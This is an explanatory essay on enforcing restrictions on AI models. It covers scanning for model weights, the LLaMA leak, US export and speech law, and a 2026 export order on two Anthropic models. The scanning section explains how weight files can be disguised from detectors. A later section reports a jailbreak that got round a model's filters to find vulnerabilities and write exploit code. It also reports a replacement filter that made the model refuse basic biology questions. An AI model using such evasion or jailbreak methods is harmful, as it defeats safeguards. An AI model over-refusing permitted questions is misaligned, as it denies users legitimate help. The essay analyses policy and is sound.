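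Apple says it has never built a back door and never will. But it can read the backups of British customers who don't have the setting, and so can the police if they have the right legal authority. The government therefore got part of the access it wanted to new customers' data without any change to the encryption. Those customers, most of whom will never interest the police, also lost protection against anyone else who might break into Apple's systems.

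Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the judges, Singh and Johnson, refused in April 2025. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty then brought their own claim.

American politicians objected because the notice could have exposed Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to withdraw the notice. Six weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second claim in July 2026.

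The Home Office still would not say whether any notice existed. In February 2026 the British information regulator accepted that position in a freedom-of-information case, ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). On 19 November the tribunal rejected it in Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026). Newspapers had already described the notice in detail, sometimes citing government sources. The tribunal held that the government had not shown that confirming the notice would harm national security, and it confirmed the notice itself. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that the ruling did not decide whether the notice is lawful.

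That question should come to a hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that Britain may not order interception outside its territory and that the Act does not let ministers dictate which security features a company offers, according to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*. Responding to the November ruling, a government spokesperson said Apple had lawfully helped the police and intelligence agencies for several years, The News' *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* reports. Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable in Britain, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

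An order like this would do little to enforce a ban on an AI model. It could help the police confirm that a suspect kept a copy in iCloud, but it would not help them identify suspects, and a suspect could keep the file on a portable drive instead.

### What scanning for model weights would need

Client-side scanning could in principle find people nobody suspects of holding a restricted model, but the scanner would have to recognise the model. Exact hash matching would miss any copy that someone had compressed, converted to another file format or trained a little further. The scanner would therefore need an equivalent of NeuralHash for model weights, with a hash that stays nearly the same after such changes.

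Ordinary alterations would leave it plenty to work with. Suppose the scanner compares two lists of weights position by position and calculates their correlation, which is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for unrelated ones. Compression to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 values. If these values are evenly spaced from three standard deviations below the average to three above, neighbouring values are 0.4 standard deviations apart. The rounding errors then have a variance of about 0.4² ÷ 12 ≈ 0.013, measured against a variance of 1 for the weights, and the correlation between the original and the compressed copy is about

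1 ÷ √1.013 ≈ 0.99.

Further training that shifted each weight by a tenth of its typical size would leave the correlation at about 0.995. Two unrelated lists of a million weights would typically show a correlation of about 0.001 by chance. Real compression formats are less regular than this, but the gap is wide enough that a scanner should easily recognise a copy whose owner has not tried to hide it.

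Hiding a copy is also easy, because the same model can be written down in many ways. For example, a tiny network might compute 2·f(3x) + 5·f(7x), where f is a fixed function. Its weights are the lists (3, 7) and (2, 5). If the owner swaps the two terms, the lists become (7, 3) and (5, 2). The network still gives the same answers, but comparing the lists position by position shows no matches.

One layer of a real model has thousands of such terms, and a short program could shuffle them all. The scanner's makers could sort the terms before comparing them, but the people hiding models could then rescale some of the weights or add a little random noise, and so on. Only one of them needs to write a good disguising program, since everyone else can download it. A new model trained to imitate a banned one's answers would have no weights in common with it, so comparing files could never find it.

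A looser comparison would catch more disguised copies but would also make it harder to tell a banned model from a similar legal one. If a state banned only a version of a popular model with its safeguards removed, that version's weights might have a correlation of 0.99 with those of the original, which thousands of businesses could be using legally. The scanner would have to ignore changes caused by compression but detect those caused by a small amount of extra training, and the two kinds of change can be about the same size.

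Apple's protections against false accusations would also need rethinking. Apple could wait for 30 matches because it was looking for collections, but one copy of a model is enough to misuse it. A scanner could instead require matches in many layers of the same file, which would make accidental matches between unrelated files extremely rare. A human reviewer could not identify a model by looking at its numbers, so somebody would have to upload at least part of the file and test it.

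The more basic difficulty is where to run the scanner. Apple could build one into its phones because it controls their software, and it planned to check only what people sent to its own servers. Someone who runs a model at home doesn't need to send it anywhere, so the scanner would have to search the files on the computer or monitor what the computer loads into its graphics card. On a machine that runs a free operating system such as Linux, the owner can remove the scanner.

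A sender could evade a scanner inside a messaging app by first putting the model into a password-protected archive, which makes the contents look like random data. People who share abuse images can do the same, but many don't bother, so scanning still catches some of them. People who run models on their own machines tend to be more comfortable with such tools.

The list of banned models would be easier to check than Apple's list. Only a few organisations may look at abuse images, but the public would often have already downloaded a banned model, so independent researchers could compute its code and confirm that the entry was what the government claimed. Apple's rule that two governments must agree would be harder to keep. Countries disagree about which models are dangerous, and if China's consent were required, no Chinese company's model would ever be listed. If the agreement of two allied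 governments were enough, the rule would not restrain either of them much.

Once every computer compared its files with an official list, adding other files to the list would take almost no extra work. Film studios and football leagues would have an obvious interest in using it against piracy, given how far anti-piracy blocking orders have already spread. A government could also use the same scanner, with no change to the software, to find a leaked document. Outsiders could not tell that the document was on the list, because they would have no copy to check against it, as they would with a model.

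## Model weights under American law: the LLaMA leak and the proposals of 2025

No government has yet scanned home computers for a banned AI model. In the best-known attempt to recall a model that had already spread, Meta sent copyright notices in March 2023 to websites that carried copies of its leaked language model LLaMA. Three months later two senators cited the leak as a reason to worry about open models. By the end of January 2025 the US government had issued an export rule on model weights, and a bill introduced in Congress could have made downloading some of them a crime.

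### The leak and the takedown notices

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running the model but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, case by case. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent link for the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that several torrents were soon in circulation. Somebody also asked Meta, through its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add a torrent link.

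LLaMA came in four versions, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, all four together take up roughly 236 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about half an hour. The smallest version, compressed to 4 bits per weight, takes up 3.5 gigabytes, about as much as a film.

Meta admitted that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but said it still thought the process balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the leak had left the model "in the worst place of all". The general public still had no official access, while any malicious person who looked for the model could get it.

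On 6 March Meta then asked Hugging Face to remove the copies on its site, and Hugging Face complied. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicised one of the requests. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, told the owner of one page that the company was investigating, and asked both the owner and Meta to reply in public.

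Two weeks later, in a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to take down llama-dl, a short program that downloaded the weights from a copy stored elsewhere. Other users had already copied the program hundreds of times. Meta's agent had looked at some of these copies and claimed that all or most of them infringed as much as the original did. Because there were more than 100 copies, GitHub accepted that claim as grounds for applying the notice to the whole group of 403 repositories.

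The notices worked on Hugging Face and GitHub because both are companies with an address and a legal reason to cooperate. They could not remove the torrents, which no company ran, or the copies that people already had. The llama-dl program helped people download the weights but did not contain them, so the weights were still available after it was removed. Meta could have joined the torrent swarm and collected downloaders' internet addresses, as film studios do, but it is not known to have sued anyone for downloading LLaMA.

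Meta also never had to prove that it owned a copyright in the weights. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that a user can contest a removal, and that GitHub then restores the content after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. A lawsuit would have raised the question of whether the weights can be copyrighted, because American copyright protects only human creations and a computer sets the weights during training. Copyright also does not help a government stop a developer from giving away its own model, which is how open weights are usually released.

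In June 2023 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), a Republican and a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes their warning that open models, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". Six weeks later Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download, with permission for many commercial uses.

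The leak is better evidence about containment than about how dangerous open models are today. Meta had a list of approved users and a legal claim that websites accepted without argument, but it still lost control within a week because it had given the files to outsiders, and only one of them had to pass them on. LLaMA was strong for its time, and CyberScoop reports that it matched or beat much larger models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM in benchmark tests, but open models have improved a great deal since.

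### The 2024 review

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the study and asked the public early in 2024 whether the government should restrict these models. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) replied that the distinction between open and closed models was somewhat arbitrary, and that the First Amendment limited the government's power to stop publication. Civil-liberties groups and academics, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned that courts might also object to export controls on First Amendment grounds.

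NTIA's report, published in July 2024, examined how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models, search engines and textbooks. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence about what models can do, compare it with set thresholds, and consider restrictions if models crossed them.

NTIA intended to monitor models by testing them, so users would have lost no privacy. But testing may show that an open model is dangerous only after thousands of people have downloaded it. Closed models usually reach a given ability some months before open ones, so testing them would give officials some warning, which would be useful only if they could act within those months. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the review now matters mainly as the most careful official attempt to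 weigh the question before the disputes of 2026.

### The export rule of January 2025

In the Biden administration's last week in office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which dealt mostly with chips but also created the first export-control category for model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with exceptions for firms from the United States and some close allies.

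The threshold was high at the time. Training the largest version of the first LLaMA took about 5 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25, a little over a third.

The rule exempted published weights, whatever the model's size. American export law generally leaves out information that anyone can freely obtain, although in the 1990s the government refused to extend that exception to encryption software. The department also exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks, and that the strongest open models still trailed the best closed ones. Closed models weaker than the best open one were exempt too, since controlling them would achieve little.

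Critics called the exemption a loophole. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the rule to restricting access to a factory while the blueprints are online, and describes the problem as effectively unsolvable. Under the exemption, a company that needed a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer could have avoided the requirement by publishing them. Few companies would publish a model that they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training and meant to sell.

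The exemption would also have made the rule easy to enforce. The rule applied only to a handful of developers who already wanted to keep their weights secret, and no official would have had to look at anybody's downloads. Khawam (2026) takes a similar view in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

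On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the framework, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding it and told officials not to enforce it. The category for weights was therefore no longer in use when the government used export law against Anthropic in June 2026.

### Senator Hawley's bill

Two weeks after the Commerce Department published its export rule, Senator Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would have banned the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled much more expensive American ones. The bill used the penalties in export-control law, under which a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

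The bill's import ban was broad enough to apply to home users, though it was not written with them in mind. Weights are technology, and since the 1990s the government had treated sending software over the internet as exporting it. Commentators therefore read "import" as covering anyone in the United States who downloaded DeepSeek's model.

To convict such a person, prosecutors would have had to prove several things.

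1. **The defendant imported the model.** Hugging Face is an American company, and large websites usually send files from a server near the user. Somebody in Ohio might receive a Chinese model from a machine in Virginia, and a court would have to decide whether that was an import at all.
2. **The model was Chinese.** Companies elsewhere alter Chinese models and publish the results under their own names. The bill did not say how much alteration would make a model American.
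3. **The defendant downloaded it.** Hugging Face's records could supply an account and an internet address, and the internet provider could match the address to a household. To show which member of the household was responsible, the police would probably need to seize a computer.
4. **The defendant did it after the ban began, and knew it was illegal.** A copy on a disk proves possession, which the bill did not forbid.

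Prosecutors could do this for a chosen suspect, with subpoenas and a search warrant. They would be much less likely to succeed against someone who had used a VPN or copied the file from a friend's drive. The threat would have worked mainly on companies. Hugging Face and the cloud providers would probably have removed Chinese models quickly, since their executives were easy to identify and would not risk prison for files that earned their companies little.

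The bill went to a Senate committee and got no further. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment would limit any American rule on publishing weights, but nobody knows how much, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. That decision would determine what the government would have to prove in court. The 1999 ruling in Bernstein's favour, which the appeals court later withdrew, covered only source code that people read.

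| If a court treats publishing weights as | The government must show |
|---|---|
| Conduct that expresses nothing | A rational reason for the rule |
| Conduct that also expresses something (intermediate scrutiny) | An important aim that has nothing to do with suppressing expression, and no more restriction of speech than the aim requires |
| Speech, restricted because of its content (strict scrutiny) | A compelling aim, and a rule narrowly tailored to it |

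The middle test comes from the case of David O'Brien, who burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the law punished him for destroying the card, whatever he meant by it. The free-speech group FIRE retells the case in *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that the First Amendment usually does not cover model weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, reasons that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights mainly tell a machine what to do. He prints the code for a tiny model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow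 the code, but even an expert can't say what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it by computer.

He also answers the objection that people can learn something by examining weights. He replies that people can learn from any object. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, he says that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech.

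Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, if a ban on weights kept people from using a model at all, it might violate those users' rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would. He thinks this seldom matters because most people use models through websites. Second, the intermediate test would apply if someone published weights as a protest against regulation. The first exception deserves more weight than he gives it, because people who work offline, or who don't want a company to see their questions, need the files themselves.

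Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches the opposite conclusion about language models. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, separates the algorithms that run a model from its weights. He accepts that the government may regulate algorithms fairly freely because they are instructions, but he considers weights to be data that represent a huge collection of human writing. Developers choose what goes into that collection and how much each part counts. In a 2024 case about social media companies, the Supreme Court confirmed that selecting and arranging other people's speech is expressive.

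Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by pointing out that nobody can read the pits on a CD either. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because somebody chose the recording that a CD player reproduces, and nobody chose the sentences a language model writes. Paradis concedes that models abstract much further from their sources, but says this doesn't matter under existing law. For instance, courts protect instrumental music even though it expresses no definite idea.

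His stronger point draws on China, where officials check whether models express approved political views and review both the training data and the answers. If weights had no protection, American officials could do the same.

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, published in Lawfare by the law professors Alan Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, defends SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to rule out extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, or take precautions against them. The professors accept that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI to criticise the government. But they argue that a rule like SB 1047 restricts weights because of what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld rules of that kind, even for source code. They compare it to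 a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though protesters can't burn effigies until it ends.

The two sides agree that a political test for models would be unconstitutional but disagree about safety rules. That disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Paradis notes that laws protecting national security have sometimes survived strict scrutiny. His argument also covers only language models. He assumes that a model trained on protein structures gets whatever protection scientific data gets, and such models are among those that raise concerns about biological weapons.

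More recent work is also divided. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, treat sharing weights as conduct, while Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, defends what models produce as speech and warns against letting the government decide what AI may say. Rozenshtein reads the older cases more persuasively, since courts that protected source code did so because people read it. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against publishing it.

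The answer would also affect Meta's claim to LLaMA. If weights contain no human expression, as Rozenshtein and his colleagues argue, Meta probably had no copyright to enforce. Meta's claim would be much stronger on Paradis's view, which draws partly on copyright law's protection of collections whose compilers used judgment in choosing and arranging the contents.

### A licence to publish

A government that required permission before publication would also face the rule against prior restraints, which Bernstein's lawyers relied on. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how a licensing system might survive that rule. Its warnings carry more weight because Mark and Scher favour restrictions. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development. The institute describes the study as a starting point by a researcher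 it mentored, outside its own field of expertise.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training but not the weights. They still advise lawmakers to assume that weights are protected, so that a licensing law would survive if a court disagreed with them. On that assumption a licensing system needs four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- prompt decisions;
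- a right to challenge a refusal in court;
- a burden on the government to justify each refusal.

The encryption rules of the 1990s lacked most of these, as the judges in Bernstein's case found.

The demand for speed would be hard to meet for AI because testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time. A developer would have a good case against an agency that delayed a model until competitors had overtaken it. Mark and Scher accept that administrative procedure may be too slow for the pace of AI development. They also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts no longer let agencies claim such broad powers under old statutes.

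A court might not require the safeguards if it found the licence content-neutral, like a rule on when a park may host concerts. Mark and Scher think safety tests could count as content-neutral because they are meant to detect dangerous conduct. But the tests evaluate what a model writes, and training a model to pass them can change its answers on other subjects, so a developer could plausibly call them censorship.

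In case strict scrutiny applies, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. They infer that a future danger, such as AI help with biological weapons, could justify a licence. The precedent is less helpful than they suggest, because the law in *Holder* covered support given in coordination with particular groups, while somebody who posts weights online is addressing everyone.

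Banning the publication of AI research would be harder still. The government would have to prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, a standard it failed to meet in 1971 when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, which left the order with little effect.

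In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published in October 2026, Vagle gives lawmakers the same practical advice as Mark and Scher. He thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and proposes that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. This seems sensible, because the protections would be a small burden for a competent agency, and without them the whole system would depend on a question that no court has settled. But they would not help people who download models. A downloader who faced prosecution would have to rely on the right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 when it struck down a law that required people to ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before receiving it.

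### What the police could search

The Fourth Amendment would restrict the other half of enforcement, the search for copies. It forbids unreasonable searches, and it requires a warrant to rest on probable cause and to name the place the police will search and the things they are looking for. It was a response to the general warrants of the colonial period, which let officers search whomever they liked. Scanning every computer in the country for one file would be close to a modern general warrant.

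The Fourth Amendment protects some kinds of evidence much better than others, and it protects traffic records least. In 1979 the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they share those numbers with the phone company. In 2008 a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to the internet addresses a customer visits and the total volume of data on the line. These are the records a monitor would use to look for large downloads from Hugging Face.

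The Supreme Court limited this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where it required a warrant for a week of a phone's location records because they revealed so much about its owner's life. Years of every household's internet connections would be revealing too, but it is far from clear that a list of large downloads would be. Users who join a public torrent swarm have an even weaker claim to protection, since they reveal their IP addresses to strangers.

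Content is better protected. Police need a judge's order to read messages in transit, and since *Riley v. California* (2014) they have generally needed a warrant to search a phone, even after arresting its owner. False alarms from traffic monitoring would make such warrants hard to get. Courts refuse to express probable cause as a percentage, but if eleven alarms in twelve point to an innocent household, as in the earlier example, an alarm alone would hardly be enough. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a payment, a message or an informant.

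Supporters of scanning have one serious argument under existing law. The Supreme Court has held that a test is not a search if it can reveal only the presence of something illegal, because nobody has a right to keep contraband private. Police may therefore let a trained dog sniff a car for drugs during a traffic stop. A scanner that reported only banned files might seem to fall under the same rule.

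The argument fits AI models badly because it requires that every copy be illegal, and most proposals would let some people hold the model, such as its developer, licensed companies or safety researchers. A match would then often reveal something lawful. The location of the search also matters. In 2012 the Court ruled that attaching a tracking device to a suspect's car was a search, and in 2013 it said the same of bringing a drug dog to the front door of a house. Putting official software on a private computer in someone's home looks much more like these cases than like the roadside sniff.

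If a law ordered companies to scan files, courts would probably treat them as agents of the government, so the Fourth Amendment would still apply. It does not apply to a company that checks files for its own reasons, which is why Apple could plan its photo scanner without a warrant.

Customs officers at the border can generally look through a traveller's devices without a warrant, so they could catch somebody carrying a model on a portable drive. But they would rarely have reason to look, since the traveller could download the model after landing.

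Businesses that need a licence have much less protection from searches than households. The state may inspect them under rules set in advance, often without suspecting an offence, though the Supreme Court held in 2015 that hotel owners must get a chance to object before they hand over their guest registers. An agency could therefore inspect AI developers, hosting sites and cloud companies regularly, but would need a separate reason to enter each home. American constitutional law thus makes enforcement easier against the few companies that supporters of controls want to regulate. Private copies, which critics say would make surveillance necessary, remain mostly out of reach.

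## The June 2026 order to keep foreign nationals off two Anthropic models

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, a letter that used export law to bar it from giving foreigners its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had released both three days earlier, and they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was on general sale, with filters that block requests for help with hacking and other dangerous work. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

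According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Within hours, the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

### The letter and the idea of a deemed export

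The department used an "is informed" letter, which its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without a published draft or comment period. BIS had earlier used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The letter to Anthropic, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence for any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*).

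That sentence combines two rules. The first restricts where the models can be used, and read literally it covered even an American citizen using Fable 5 from Paris. The second restricts who can use them and relies on the concept of a deemed export, which the government had also applied to encryption software in the 1990s. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle receives controlled technology from a colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to Canada.

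"Foreign person" is narrower than "foreign national", the term in Anthropic's announcement. Department of Justice guidance (2024) counts citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as US persons for export control. A French citizen with a green card could therefore have used Fable 5 in Chicago, but a French exchange student could not have.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that such services in China or Russia would use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*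 (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some basis, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

### Whether using a model exports it

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Anthropic's customers receive the models' answers but never their weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. This suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

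Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have meant to control.

| What the government controls | Who is affected | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who can handle the files | Small, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Certain answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who ask for them | The government must say which controlled items the answers help to build or use |
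| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had not treated remote use as an export |

The letter named the models as a whole rather than particular answers, so the third reading fits it best. The government's strongest argument for that reading is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. On this view, access gradually transfers the technology to the rival.

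Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to the model with sharing object code, the form of software that computers run. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is a good legal argument, but distillation may be the greater practical risk, since Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of it.

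The same essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for widely available software. This seems to conflict with the first argument, because if customers who use Fable 5 never receive the technology, it is hard to see how Anthropic has published it.

The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little for a court to block.

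### What it would take to sort users by nationality

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An email address and a payment card do not show citizenship. An internet address shows roughly where a connection comes from, unless the user uses a VPN, so Anthropic could have cut off most users abroad. But foreigners in the United States would have kept their access, and Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties.

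With more time, Anthropic could have asked for identity documents. It already checked some users' age or identity through an outside company, Persona. According to Anthropic's help page, users need a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and the process usually takes under five minutes. If 100 million people each spent five minutes on it, the total would be 8.3 million hours, about what 5,000 people work in a year.

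That procedure would not have satisfied the order. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that in most states a driver's licence doesn't show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can hold one. Anthropic would have needed green cards from permanent residents, proof of status from refugees, and passports or birth certificates from citizens, many of whom have no passport.

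Lawful users would have given up a lot of personal information. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* lists ID scans, selfies and templates of facial geometry among the data that existing checks can involve. A nationality check would have added immigration status, which a refugee may have good reason to keep from a company. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, so the check would have linked a user's verified legal identity to a month of their questions.

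Persona, rather than Anthropic, stores the documents. Gizmodo reports that researchers had found Persona checking people's biometric data against government watchlists, and that the chat service Discord then dropped its plan to use the company. An Anthropic engineer said the identity checks applied to few users and had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos.

Even a thorough check would have let some foreigners through. If 50 million applied and it wrongly accepted one in a thousand, 50,000 would get in. Lutnick was worried about military intelligence services, which could obtain a stolen American identity or pay an American for the use of an account much more easily than a student could.

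Employers would have had to check their own staff, because Anthropic deals with the company and may know little about the person behind each login. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised firms to work out which users had access and whether any were foreign nationals.

American employers check new staff's right to work, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that workers choose which documents to show, and these might not reveal citizenship. Employers generally may not demand more documents than they need. According to the law firm Reed Smith, one company paid $365,000 to settle claims that it had broken anti-discrimination rules while trying to comply with export controls. A cautious employer would therefore have to ask everyone the same question, including citizens. Colleagues could guess a person's immigration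 status from whether that person had lost access to the tool.

Resellers would have had to run the same checks on their own customers, whom they know less well. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and other firms build them into products whose users never deal with Anthropic. Anthropic or the government might have asked these companies for their customer lists as proof of the checks.

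Automated calls are the hardest to classify because a program makes the request. Greenberg Traurig warns that the duty could extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes prompts, code or other data to a controlled model. For example, a firm in Ohio might use Fable 5 to summarise customers' emails overnight, and an employee from Mexico on a work visa might read the summaries in the morning.

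To show that it had released nothing to a foreign person, the firm would need to record who started each job, who could read the result and what each person's status was. The logs would also show managers in detail how people entitled to use the model spent their working day.

### The disputed bypass

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's filters. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a post in which David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the administration's side. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that the bypass was clearly serious because it let people operate a cyberweapon.

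Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code.

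The company ran these tests on its own product while it was losing business, and they cover one report, but they are more specific than anything the government has published. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but he did not describe the findings.

Officials may have had a second worry. According to Tom's Hardware, the news site Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the bypass, and that the company blocks access from inside China.

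The government's motives are harder to judge because it had quarrelled with Anthropic earlier in the year. The Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the quarrel, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

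### How access came back

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown. The government had begun to approve access by organisation, so nobody's nationality had to be checked.

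In a letter of 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Customers around the world could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved organisations.

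Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. This gives some support to Sacks's claim that a fix was possible. But the filter also stops more harmless requests in ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained the model had also begun to refuse basic biology questions.

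### Reactions to the order

The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on 13 June and promoted it as available across borders. The Japanese laboratory Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls these announcements a response to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but such models take a long time to train, so the releases are poor evidence that the order caused anyone to build an alternative. The order did give foreign customers a new reason to want a model they could run themselves.

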